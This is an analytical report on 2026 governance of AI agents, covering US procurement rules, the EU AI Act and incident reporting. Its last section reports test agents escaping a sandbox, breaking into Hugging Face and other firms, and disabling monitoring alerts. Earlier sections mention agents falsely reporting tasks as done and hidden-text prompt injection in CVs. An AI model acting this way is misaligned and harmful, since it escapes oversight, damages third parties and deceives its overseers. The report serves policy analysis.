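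GSA (2025), the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for much of the government, announced in August 2025 that AI services would get priority. To qualify, according to FedRAMP, a service must:

- offer business features such as single sign-on, access based on each employee's role, and SCIM, which manages accounts across systems
- keep customers' data separate, and not let information from training on it leave the customer's environment without permission
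- show demand from at least five major agencies, or have a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers
- be on sale through GSA's main catalogue of contracts
- be able to meet the requirements of FedRAMP 20x, a faster and more automated process, within two months.

The process was still a pilot in spring 2026. FedRAMP received 14 qualifying submissions for the second phase, which was open to prioritised AI services and some others (FedRAMP, 2026). It authorised the first group of providers on 6 March and six more by 27 April.

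None of the five criteria concerns how well an agent behaves. The features on the list would help the farm agency control which employees can use the loan agent, but they would not show whether the agent rejects good applications or obeys instructions hidden in a document. In this respect, FedRAMP's assessment is closer to a SOC 2 report than to AIUC-1's tests. Some authorised services will also let agencies build many different agents. Google's "Gemini for Government", which GSA offered to agencies at a discount in 2025, combined an AI platform, cloud services and agentic AI, according to MeriTalk. An agency that uses such a platform to build an agent with access to every farmer's file is responsible for that choice. NIST's planned overlays for agents could eventually help the agency choose the right controls.

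### GSA's AI clause

GSA has gone further than OMB by writing a contract clause that names agents. It published a first draft in March 2026 and a second in June. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that GSA issued the final version in late September as a "class deviation", a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Contracting officers could use the clause at once, and it became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October. They may also add it to existing contracts. GSA still plans a formal rule, with another round of public comment, and can withdraw the clause until that rule is in place.

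The clause could reach many vendors because GSA runs contracts that the whole government uses. The law firm Alston & Bird says GSA intended the June draft for several of these, including the Federal Supply Schedule, a large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts. GSA planned to add the final clause to the catalogue in November.

According to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026), the clause covers purchases of large language models (LLMs), chatbots, "agentic" systems and similar products if the LLM is a material feature and handles government data. The loan agent would clearly qualify, but an agent that the vendor uses only in its own accounts department would not.

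Under the clause, as Wiley and Will describe it:

- The vendor must report a material violation within 72 hours.
- It has seven days to report a material change that significantly increases bias, weakens the safety guardrails or makes the output less accurate.
- It must make reasonable efforts to have the model answer factual questions accurately, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty.
- It must use its best efforts to vet subcontractors for AI, and show compliance through documents that include "subcontractor attestations".
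- The government may run automated tests of the model and suspend its use at any time.
- The clause overrides any conflicting terms of the vendor's own, including those that a user accepts by clicking.

If the government terminates the contract because of the vendor's failure, the vendor is liable for the cost of decommissioning the system only up to 25% of the affected order. On a $2 million order for the loan agent, the limit would be $500,000.

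The duty to report changes is useful, but it leaves the vendor to judge first whether a change weakens the guardrails. Suppose the vendor installs a model that reads applications better but is easier to fool with hidden instructions. The change probably weakens the guardrails, but a vendor that tested only for accuracy might not know. Even a vendor that knows has a week to report the change, and the agent could process many applications in that time.

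The "subcontractor attestations" may only be self-declarations. They still have some value, because a false one could support a claim for breach of contract or, if the subcontractor knew it was false, a case under the False Claims Act.

### The dispute over ideological content

An executive order of July 2025 requires agencies to buy only LLMs that follow "unbiased AI principles". Earlier drafts of the contract clause would have made these principles contractual duties. The final clause mostly drops the phrase, though vendors must still provide related documents on request. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) quotes the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman, who welcomed the change because she considered the requirement unworkable "both technically and contractually".

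The government may still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but doesn't know what that phrase means. She worries that officials could use it to reject vendors over views they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, another rights group, sees a similar risk in the duty to prioritise "objectivity", although he thinks the final version leaves less room for political abuse than the drafts did.

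The vagueness matters more because of the power to suspend. In the June draft, a suspension could last until the vendor had dealt with performance problems. The final clause lets the government suspend an LLM at any time, so a vendor that fails an ideological test may have few grounds to contest a suspension. An agency should be able to switch off an agent that is doing damage before anyone has proved a breach, but GSA could have protected vendors better by requiring officials to give a reason afterwards.

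### States, other countries and private buyers

American states can use the same method. In 2024 California began asking companies that bid for state contracts to disclose in writing whether their product includes generative AI. Under the state's standard wording, failure to disclose may void the contract. The state can also reject a bid it considers too risky, or add special terms. The disclosure is only a self-declaration, but bidders have a strong reason to make it accurate.

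Australia separates duties on agencies from terms for vendors, as OMB does. Its policy on AI in government, which took effect in September 2024, requires most federal agencies to name an official accountable for AI and to publish a statement on how they use it. The Digital Transformation Agency also publishes model contract clauses for AI, which apply to a vendor only if the agency chooses to include them in the contract. The policy and the clauses cover AI in general, including agents.

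Private buyers often start with a questionnaire. Many American universities use a shared one called HECVAT, which covers SOC 2 audits among many other topics. Its 2025 version added questions about AI. A vendor's answers describe its practices on the day it fills in the form, so a university that wants those practices to continue should attach the answers to the contract and require the vendor to report changes.

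Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends that private buyers borrow from GSA. A typical notice tells the customer when the vendor will retire a model. Zava wants customers also to be able to test the new model before they have to depend on it. With that window, the online shop could have tried its own trick emails on the refund agent's new model and kept the old model if the new one failed.

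Zava acknowledges that private buyers may lack GSA's bargaining power. A small shop probably can't make a large AI company postpone a change. It may do better with the smaller vendor that built the agent, which could promise to stay on the old model for a few weeks as long as the AI company still offers it.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

AI companies also set terms for buyers, and commonly forbid some uses of their models. In August 2025, Anthropic was one of the companies with a discounted agreement to supply federal agencies, MeriTalk reported. By early 2026 it was in a public dispute with the Pentagon, which wanted to be able to use Anthropic's model Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic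 asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026).

Each side had a reasonable concern. A military can't easily plan if a supplier decides which lawful operations its product may support. But allowing any lawful use is a weak limit where legislators have not yet considered what AI makes possible, such as combining millions of people's commercially available records into individual profiles.

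After failing to agree on terms with Anthropic, the Pentagon went beyond the usual response of not doing business and designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a company out of defence contracts. It used two different laws to do this, and the courts have reached different results.

| | California ruling | Appeals court ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Date | August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
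| Result | The designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech | The designation stands, by two votes to one |
| What followed | The appeals court upheld the parallel designation a month later | Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case |

In September, the appeals court's majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer (*Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). The ruling still stood in mid-November.

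That argument alone would apply to almost every AI company, because almost all of them can change their models. The Pentagon had more reason to worry about a supplier that had already objected to some of its plans. But Anthropic stated its objections openly during negotiations, when a buyer would want to hear them. If doing so can lead to a designation, other sellers may keep quiet about their limits until after they have signed.

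The dispute also influenced what GSA asked of other vendors. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* notes that the first draft of the AI clause followed the government's break with Anthropic. That draft would have let the government use a vendor's AI for "any lawful Government purpose" throughout the contract, but GSA withdrew this licence in June, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). The final clause still overrides a vendor's conflicting terms. A vendor's ban on using its agent for surveillance may therefore survive if nothing in the clause contradicts it, but a vendor that wants to keep the ban would be safer getting the agency's express agreement in the contract.

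## July 2026: what European Union law requires of agents

The European Union's AI Act applies to every company that sells an AI system in the EU or uses one there professionally, whereas a purchasing clause binds only the parties that sign the contract. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act and postponed its strictest rules until December 2027 or later, so companies now have to prepare for rules that are not yet enforceable.

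### Why the Act covers agents without naming them

The Act regulates "AI systems". Article 3 defines these broadly, as machine-based systems that work with varying levels of autonomy and infer from their input how to produce outputs, such as recommendations or decisions, that can influence their surroundings. In *AI Agents Under EU Law*, Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that agents meet every part of this definition. The online shop's refund agent, for example, works with some autonomy, infers from a customer's message what to do, and changes the shop's accounts.

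The European Commission reaches the same conclusion. An agent usually consists of a general-purpose AI model with an interface and tools around it, so the rules for AI systems apply to the whole agent and the rules for general-purpose models apply to the model inside it. The Commission adds that the Act's bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people may require safeguards in an agent's design. A sales agent might discover by itself that frightening elderly customers increases sales, and its developer could be held responsible even if nobody instructed the agent to do this.

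The legal requirements for an agent depend much more on its purpose than on how it works. Nannini and colleagues point out that an agent that summarises meetings may be subject only to transparency requirements, while one with the same architecture that screens job applications has to meet the full set of high-risk requirements.

### Three parties with different duties

Suppose a software vendor builds a recruitment agent on an AI company's model, and a hotel chain uses it to hire receptionists. The agent reads applications, ranks the applicants, asks some of them questions by chat, and sends invitations and rejections. The Act divides the duties among the AI company, the vendor and the hotel chain.

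| Party | In the example | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The AI company | Document the model, have a copyright policy, publish a summary of the training data, and manage severe risks if the model is powerful enough |
| Agent provider | The vendor | Manage risks, build in logging and human oversight, secure the agent, assess its conformity and register it |
| Deployer | The hotel chain | Follow the vendor's instructions, choose competent people to oversee the agent, keep logs and inform applicants |

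The vendor is entitled to the AI company's documentation, but it still has to look for any weakness that affects hiring and isn't in the documentation.

A company that adds tools and instructions to somebody else's model does not become a model provider. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines, it becomes one only if it retrains the model with more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

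It is easier to become the provider of a high-risk system by accident. Under Article 25, this happens to anyone who puts their own name on such a system, modifies it substantially, or changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. If a manager at the hotel chain told a general office agent to rank 800 job applications, the chain could take on all the vendor's duties in the table. Sellers of general-purpose agents can't predict what customers will do with them, so Nannini and colleagues advise sellers either to exclude uses such as hiring, both in the contract and in the software, or to design for the strictest rules.

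### The code of practice for models

The duties of model providers have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine providers that break them. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes a model has such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53. The Commission can also designate a smaller model as having systemic risk, and it considers that the model's autonomy and use of tools can be decisive.

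Since July 2025 these companies have been able to follow a voluntary code of practice. Its transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk. A company that follows the safety chapter writes a framework for managing severe risks and considers how its model might behave as an agent.

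The framework must also state who is responsible for what. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) lists four responsibilities: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance about it. One executive might own the risk that a model helps with cyberattacks, while a separate team checks whether the executive's controls work.

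A provider can use the code to show that it meets its duties, but the code does not give a presumption of conformity. Nannini and colleagues list it as giving one, which appears to be a mistake. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), only harmonised standards give that presumption. The Commission had not yet requested any for models.

Unlike SB 53, the Act does not make a developer's own framework enforceable. The Commission would have to show that the developer broke one of the Act's duties, though failure to follow the framework might be good evidence of that. The code also does not cover what others build with the model, so the hotel chain can learn little from the AI company's good record about whether the agent ranks applicants fairly.

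### The dates after the July amendment

The Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The main dates are now as follows.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties of model providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and fines for model providers |
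| 2 December 2026 | Two new bans, and the duty to mark AI-generated content for systems that were on sale before August |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

The new bans concern sexual images made without consent and child sexual abuse material, so they will affect few agents that do office work.

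The preamble to the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and to member states that were slow to set up the necessary authorities. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that the Commission had wanted to start the high-risk rules only once standards and other support were available. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, which are easier for companies to plan for, but some standards may still be missing in December 2027.

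The amendment also narrows the rules for regulated products. AI that only makes a product more convenient or efficient does not count as a safety component merely because it is inside the product. An agent that shortens lift waiting times would probably fall outside the high-risk rules for this reason, but one that decides when to apply the emergency brake would not.

### An agent that ranks job applicants

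Annex III lists recruitment as a high-risk use, including filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The hotel chain can't avoid the rules by having a manager make the final choice. The Act is stricter here than the American guidance on federal hiring. An exception for systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks might cover an agent that only books interview rooms. But it never covers systems that profile people, and ranking applicants by their personal qualities is profiling.

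Six of the resulting duties are especially relevant to the tools in the earlier sections. They apply from 2 December 2027, except for one part of the disclosure duty, which has applied since 2 August 2026. The maximum fine for breaking them is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The table shows the most that each tool could prove.

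| Duty | Agent ID | Policy Card | ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | AIUC-1 certificate and test results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Nothing | Which rules the vendor chose | The vendor has a procedure for assessing risks | The agent coped with certain attacks and difficult cases |
| Logging | Which agent an entry refers to | What the vendor planned to record | Logging is part of the management system, if the vendor selected that control | An auditor examined actual logs |
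| Human oversight | Whom the agent works for | Which actions need approval | Somebody is responsible for oversight | The approval step works in the live product |
| Cybersecurity | A request came from this agent | Which actions the software should block | The vendor manages security risks | The agent resisted the attacks in the tests |
| Registration | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| Disclosure | Other software can tell that an agent is involved | The agent has a rule to identify itself | The vendor has a policy on informing people | The agent identified itself, if the tests covered this |

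#### Risk management

Article 9 requires the vendor to identify foreseeable risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, reduce them to an acceptable level, and keep doing so for as long as the agent is on the market. In recruitment, an obvious risk is discrimination. For example, an agent that marks applicants down for career gaps may rank mothers lower even if it doesn't use sex as a criterion.

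The ISO/IEC 42001 certificate would show that the vendor has a process for finding such problems, but not that it found this one. AIUC-1's tests could show that the agent doesn't invent qualifications, but none of the standard's six areas is specifically about discrimination in hiring. The vendor would need to test the rankings themselves, which may require sensitive data such as applicants' ethnicity. The July amendment lets deployers as well as providers use such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and with safeguards, so the hotel chain could also run its own test.

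#### Logging

The agent must automatically record events that help people identify risks and monitor its operation. Both the vendor and the hotel chain must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

A valid Policy Card could break this rule. The card's validator compares how long logs are kept only with the interval between reviews, so it would accept monthly reviews and logs kept for 60 days. An agent ID would help investigators connect log entries from several agents, but it can't show that an entry is true. Nannini and colleagues cite an experiment in which agents reported finishing a task when they had not. The log should therefore come from the systems the agent acts on, such as the email server that sent the rejection, and not just from the agent's own account.

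#### Human oversight

Article 14 requires the vendor to design the agent so that people can understand its limits, notice problems, and override or stop it. The hotel chain must assign the job of overseeing the agent to people with the necessary training and authority.

A Policy Card could require a manager's approval before the agent rejects anyone, and an AIUC-1 auditor could confirm that the agent waits for it. Neither would show that the manager reads the applications. Suppose the agent recommends 40 of the 800 applicants and the manager studies only those. If 5% of the other 760 deserve an interview, the manager will never learn that the agent overlooked 38 good candidates. Reading a random sample of 60 rejected applications would be a better check, because the chance that the sample includes none of the 38 is less than 5%.

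In guidance from February 2026, summarised by Nannini and colleagues, the Spanish data protection authority says that an agent without human oversight should not handle untrusted material, have access to sensitive data and take actions that affect people all at the same time. The recruitment agent does all three when it reads strangers' CVs, stores their personal details and rejects applicants.

#### Cybersecurity

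Article 15 requires the agent to resist attempts by outsiders to change its behaviour. For example, an applicant could hide a line of white text in a CV telling the agent to rank it first. AIUC-1's test results are the best evidence of the four for this requirement, because the testers try this kind of attack.

Passing the tests still would not prove compliance. Nannini and colleagues argue that the Act requires limits enforced outside the model, whereas IMDA only recommends them. The recruitment agent needs to read applications but not delete them, so the software should give it no way to delete them. A Policy Card could provide such a limit if a gateway enforced it. Even then, the card would not stop the hidden text from changing the ranking, because the agent has permission to rank.

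#### Registration

Before selling the agent, the vendor must register itself and its product in an EU database. None of the four tools can replace this registration. An agent ID identifies one instance of the agent, while the registration covers the whole product, which might have thousands of instances at hundreds of companies.

The database is the closest thing in EU law to the registers that legal scholars have proposed for agents, but it is much less detailed. Public authorities must register their use of a listed system, but private employers generally do not have to. A rejected applicant could therefore learn from the database that the vendor's agent exists, but not that the hotel chain uses it.

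#### Disclosure

Since August 2026, providers have had to design AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, unless it is obvious. The recruitment agent must make this clear when it questions applicants by chat. The same should apply if it writes to an applicant's former employer for a reference.

From December 2027, the hotel chain must also tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them, even if they never exchange a message with the agent. An agent ID would not satisfy either duty, because it informs other software, not the applicant.

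### A refund agent outside the list

Annex III does not list refunds, so the vendor of the online shop's agent doesn't have to register it or meet the Act's requirements for risk management, logging and human oversight. The agent must still let customers know that it is an AI system, and the general bans apply to it. The shop may want the other protections anyway, and its customers may ask for them. The AI Act requires no conformity assessment for such an agent, so ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates don't have to substitute for one.

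If the shop also let the agent decide which customers could pay in instalments, the agent would probably be assessing their creditworthiness, which is on the list of high-risk uses. The shop could then become the provider of a high-risk system because it had changed the agent's purpose, even if the model, tools and chat window stayed the same.

### How a harmonised standard helps

The Act's high-risk requirements are broad. Article 15, for example, requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity but does not specify which attacks a recruitment agent must withstand. Harmonised standards fill in the detail. A system that follows them is presumed to conform to the requirements they cover, although an authority can still show that it falls short.

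Experts at the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC write the standards for the AI Act. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the Commission then reviews whether each text accurately reflects the Act. The Commission will publish the reference that starts the presumption of conformity only if the text does so.

ISO/IEC 42001 has not gone through this process, so a certificate gives no presumption of conformity, however good the audit was. Its content also differs from the Act's. According to Nannini and colleagues, ISO/IEC 42001 manages risks to the organisation, while the Act addresses risks to people outside it. This slightly overstates the difference, since the standard also requires a company to assess effects on people. But the standard lets the company set many of its own objectives and controls, whereas the company must follow every part of the Act that applies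 to it.

The European counterpart for quality management is EN 18286 (prEN 18286 in draft). CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard to support the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) reports that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026 and that the Commission published its reference on 14 October. The companion standards are not ready.

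| Standard | Subject | Article of the Act | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 18286 | Quality management | 17 | Reference published |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | 9 | Draft, sent out for comment in May |
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging, transparency, human oversight | 12 to 14 | In development |
| prEN 18229-2 | Accuracy and robustness | 15 | In development |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15 | Draft, sent out for comment in May |
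| prEN 18283 | Bias | 10 | In development |
| prEN 18284 | Data quality | 10 | In development |

EN 18286 covers the vendor's quality management system, meaning its procedures for designing, testing and monitoring the agent. It gives no presumption that the agent resists hidden text or that its logs are adequate. The standard's exact effect is also somewhat uncertain, because the European Commission's request to the standards bodies describes the presumption as covering Articles 9 to 15, but quality management is in Article 17. A vendor should check which articles the Commission's decision mentions before relying on the standard.

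CEN and CENELEC missed the original April 2025 deadline for the standards and a second one in August 2025, then shortened their procedures to catch up. The catalogue entry for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) gives January 2027 as the publication date, after which the Commission must still review the text. Outsiders also find it hard to follow how the experts write these standards. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reported that the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission in November 2026 to make the process more transparent. Her request matters because the standards will in practice determine much of what "appropriate" means.

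### Why the vendor can assess itself

No outside auditor has to approve the recruitment agent. The vendor examines its own quality management system and technical documentation, signs an EU declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark. Among the uses in Annex III, only some biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, need an outside assessor. By contrast, the Act classes AI in regulated products as high-risk only if the product already needs an outside assessment.

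According to the Act's preamble, legislators limited outside assessment, at least at first, because product certifiers had little experience with the risks of AI in areas such as hiring. This was understandable in 2024, but companies such as AIUC and its auditors have since shown that a market exists for outside tests of agents.

For systems it calls high-risk, the EU accepts the vendor's own declaration that the system complies, so it has to rely on penalties and on the power to take a product off the market. National authorities can demand the vendor's documents and, in some cases, its source code. Whether this works will depend on how often they make these demands.

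ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1 certificates are based on independent examination of the vendor or the agent, but they have no special status under the Act. The vendor's own declaration has legal force, even if no one else has examined the agent. A careful hotel chain would therefore ask for both an independent certificate and the vendor's declaration.

### Can an agent whose behaviour drifts comply?

Suppose the recruitment agent keeps a record of which applicants the hotel managers hired and, over a year, gradually ranks similar applicants higher. Nobody has changed the model, the tools or the written rules, but the agent no longer behaves as it did when the vendor assessed it.

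Under the Act, a "substantial modification" is a change that the provider did not plan for in its first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. It requires a new assessment. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three situations:

- An agent that chooses among documented tools, or uses information from the current session, has not been modified, as long as the provider tested and documented this behaviour.
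- An agent that retrains itself on new data may have been modified, if the provider did not assess this in advance.
- An agent that develops new habits through memory or unexpected combinations of tools is the hardest case, because the change has no clear beginning.

They conclude that a high-risk agent with "untraceable" drift can't comply. A vendor that can't tell whether its agent has changed can't know whether its assessment is still valid or carry out the monitoring the Act requires. They also note that EU product law developed its concept of modification for separate events, such as software updates, so the concept fits gradual change poorly.

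The paper describes this as "the current legal position", but the high-risk requirements did not apply when it came out in April 2026. They will not apply to recruitment until December 2027, so a vendor that sells such an agent today does not break them.

The conclusion seems right as a prediction for December 2027 if the drift is undetectable. Article 12 requires logs that help to identify substantial modifications, and a vendor that cannot notice such modifications could hardly meet that requirement. But much drift is easier to detect than "untraceable" suggests, because a vendor can discover that an agent has changed without understanding why.

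To check for drift, the vendor can have the agent rank the same 500 old applications every week. The vendor first repeats the test on the day of release to measure how much the results vary by chance. If two release-day runs usually share at least 46 of their top 50 applicants, and a run six months later shares only 35 with the first, the agent has almost certainly changed. The vendor must test the agent with the memory it has built up at the hotel chain, since a fresh copy would show no drift.

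Monitoring real decisions is harder, because the applicants are different each month. Suppose the agent treats men and women equally and shortlists 20% of each. With *n* applicants of each sex, the gap between the two groups will stay, about 95% of the time, within roughly

2 × √(2 × 0.2 × 0.8 / *n*).

With 400 men and 400 women, the margin of error for the difference between the two groups is nearly 6 percentage points, so a real bias of 4 points could easily be mistaken for chance. With 3,200 of each, the margin is 2 points. A single hotel chain may therefore miss a bias that the vendor could find by combining several customers' results.

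Nannini and colleagues also point out that nobody can test everything an agent might do. An agent with *k* tools that takes *n* steps has up to *kⁿ* possible paths, so ten tools and six steps give a million. This is a good reason to give the agent fewer tools, since three tools and four steps give only 81 paths. The Act requires the vendor to choose suitable measures in advance and test against them, but it does not require exhaustive tests.

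The vendor can also prevent much of the drift by deleting the agent's memory after each vacancy, fixing the list of tools and, as Nannini and colleagues recommend, saving a copy of every version. If the agent is meant to keep learning, the vendor can describe the expected changes in its first assessment, and under Article 43 those changes then don't count as a substantial modification.

The conclusion therefore applies only to high-risk agents whose vendors can't or don't measure what the agents do. Even those vendors may be able to sell their agents for a while, because they assess their own compliance and an authority may not ask for the logs until somebody complains.

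### Whether technology-neutral rules are enough

The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, concluded in a report that the technical standards "will likely fail to fully address risks from agents". Nannini and colleagues quote this conclusion, agree with it, and identify three gaps in the drafts of early 2026. The drafts did not cover agents that delegate work to other agents, memory that builds up over many sessions, or agents that find and use tools nobody listed in advance.

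The last gap is partly in the Act itself. Providers of high-risk systems must have written agreements with the suppliers of their components and tools. But if the recruitment agent starts using a diploma-verification website it found, the vendor has no contract with the website's operator and may not know the agent uses the site. The operator has almost no duties under the Act, even if an applicant is rejected because the site gave a wrong answer.

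The opposite view is that technology-neutral rules are sufficient. This fits the Commission's answer on agents, and a neutral definition does not need rewriting whenever the technology changes. The recruitment example largely supports this view, because all six duties make sense for an agent even though legislators wrote them for AI systems in general. Detailed rules can also come too early. A European working group on browser security excluded browsers with AI agents from its draft standard because its members thought the technology too new and unstable to standardise.

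The two views are partly about different things. The Act's definition is good enough to decide whether the law applies to an agent, while The Future Society argues that the standards won't show a vendor how to comply. Better guidance could solve most of this problem without a new law. The Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification already discuss interconnected systems, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026). But guidance can't create duties for the operator of the diploma website. Until legislators create them, the vendor's safest course is to stop the agent from using any tool not on its list.

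The Commission describes its views on agents as "only preliminary", and it has sought outside help with evaluating agents' safety and security. It is too early to treat its answer as a final judgement that the Act needs no changes.

### Other EU laws that an agent can trigger

An agent's actions may bring in several other laws, whether or not the AI Act classes it as high-risk.

| What the agent does | Law that may apply |
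|---|---|
| Handles personal data | The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects, such as rejecting a job applicant |
| Reads private emails or messages | The ePrivacy Directive |
| Runs as software that customers install | The Cyber Resilience Act, mostly from December 2027 |
| Publishes or moderates content on an online platform | The Digital Services Act |
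| Uses data from connected devices, such as smart meters | The Data Act |
| Works for a bank or insurer | The Digital Operational Resilience Act |
| Helps to run an energy network or another essential service | The NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity |
| Suggests medical diagnoses | The Medical Device Regulation |
| Injures someone or damages property because of a defect | The revised Product Liability Directive, for products sold from 9 December 2026 |

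Some of these laws overlap with the AI Act. If a high-risk agent is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act and meets that law's security requirements, it counts as meeting the AI Act's cybersecurity requirements. An agent that customers use only through a website may fall outside the Cyber Resilience Act, and its vendor would then have to show compliance with the AI Act directly. The first European standard for the Cyber Resilience Act appeared on 18 November 2026, according to the European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act*.

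## July to December 2026: agent break-ins and the duty to report them

Agents that AI companies were testing began to break into other organisations' computers more than a year before the EU's strictest rules for agents were due to apply. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which investigated, found that about 700 agents took part. Other companies soon reported incidents of their own.

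| Company | What its agents did | How the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI announced it on 21 July |
| Anthropic | Broke into outside systems in four incidents | Anthropic disclosed them between 30 July and 9 September |
| Meta | Broke into another company's system | Meta confirmed it in August |
| Google | Broke into three companies' systems | Google confirmed it in September |

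No law appears to have required these public statements. The reporting laws that might apply require a company to tell an authority, not the public, and California keeps the reports it receives confidential. The companies may therefore have filed reports that outsiders have not seen.

*OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* (Kobie, 2026) reported on 10 September that incidents at both companies had gone further than the companies first said. In November, California's attorney general alleged that OpenAI had admitted to his office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

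### Four sets of reporting rules

Zhang and Kodama (2025) wrote in *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* that rules in the EU and US states were converging on written safety policies for the most powerful models. The rules on reporting incidents differ more.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU code of practice | EU AI Act, Article 73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of the largest models | Much the same developers | Companies that signed the code's safety chapter | Providers of high-risk AI systems |
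| Trigger | A "critical safety incident" | Much the same | Serious cybersecurity breaches, deaths and other serious harm involving the model | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other harm | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for most other incidents |
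| Recipient | The Office of Emergency Services, or the police or a similar authority in an emergency | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The national market surveillance authority |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation, for large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the code, but €15 million or 3% of turnover for breaking the Act's own reporting duty | Set by each member state |
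| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | In practice December 2027, for uses such as recruitment |

Most of these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so a developer with poor monitoring gets more time than one that notices at once. Suppose an agent breaks into a hospital's computers on 1 July, the hospital tells the developer on 20 July, and the developer concludes on 25 July that the incident is reportable. The code's deadline for a cybersecurity breach would be 25 July, New York's 28 July and California's 4 August, 34 days after the break-in.

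### Whether a break-in during a test is reportable

SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion of damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

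As far as the public knows, the attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion of damage, so only the last category could apply. That category excludes tests designed to provoke deception, but OpenAI was testing its agents' cybersecurity skills, so the exclusion probably wouldn't apply. The harder questions are whether the agents deceived OpenAI and whether this made a catastrophe materially more likely. The developer, which has an interest in answering no, is the first to judge both.

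*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI said agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. This may fit California's definition better than the break-in does, although it may not have harmed anyone outside the company.

SB 53's duty to report incidents also covers those that happen inside the company, and a report must state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. Developers usually don't have to report a break-in because it did too little damage.

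New York's law did not apply in 2026. Since its trigger is so similar, it will mostly make developers report the same incidents sooner.

The EU code covers break-ins much better, because it lists cyberattacks among serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, but Meta refused. Meta still has to report serious incidents under the AI Act itself if its model has systemic risk, though without the code's fixed deadlines.

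It is less clear that the duty covers experimental models. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. A developer could argue that a closed test of an unreleased model is exempt. The Commission could reply that the model was a new version of one already on sale, or that a test whose agents reached real companies took place in real-world conditions. The Commission also could not fine model providers until 2 August, after the attack on Hugging Face.

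Article 73 would apply to these break-ins only if the agent was a high-risk system already on the EU market. It is better suited to cases like the hotel chain's recruitment agent. If the vendor discovered in 2028 that the agent had unlawfully rejected women because of career gaps, the vendor would generally have 15 days to report this.

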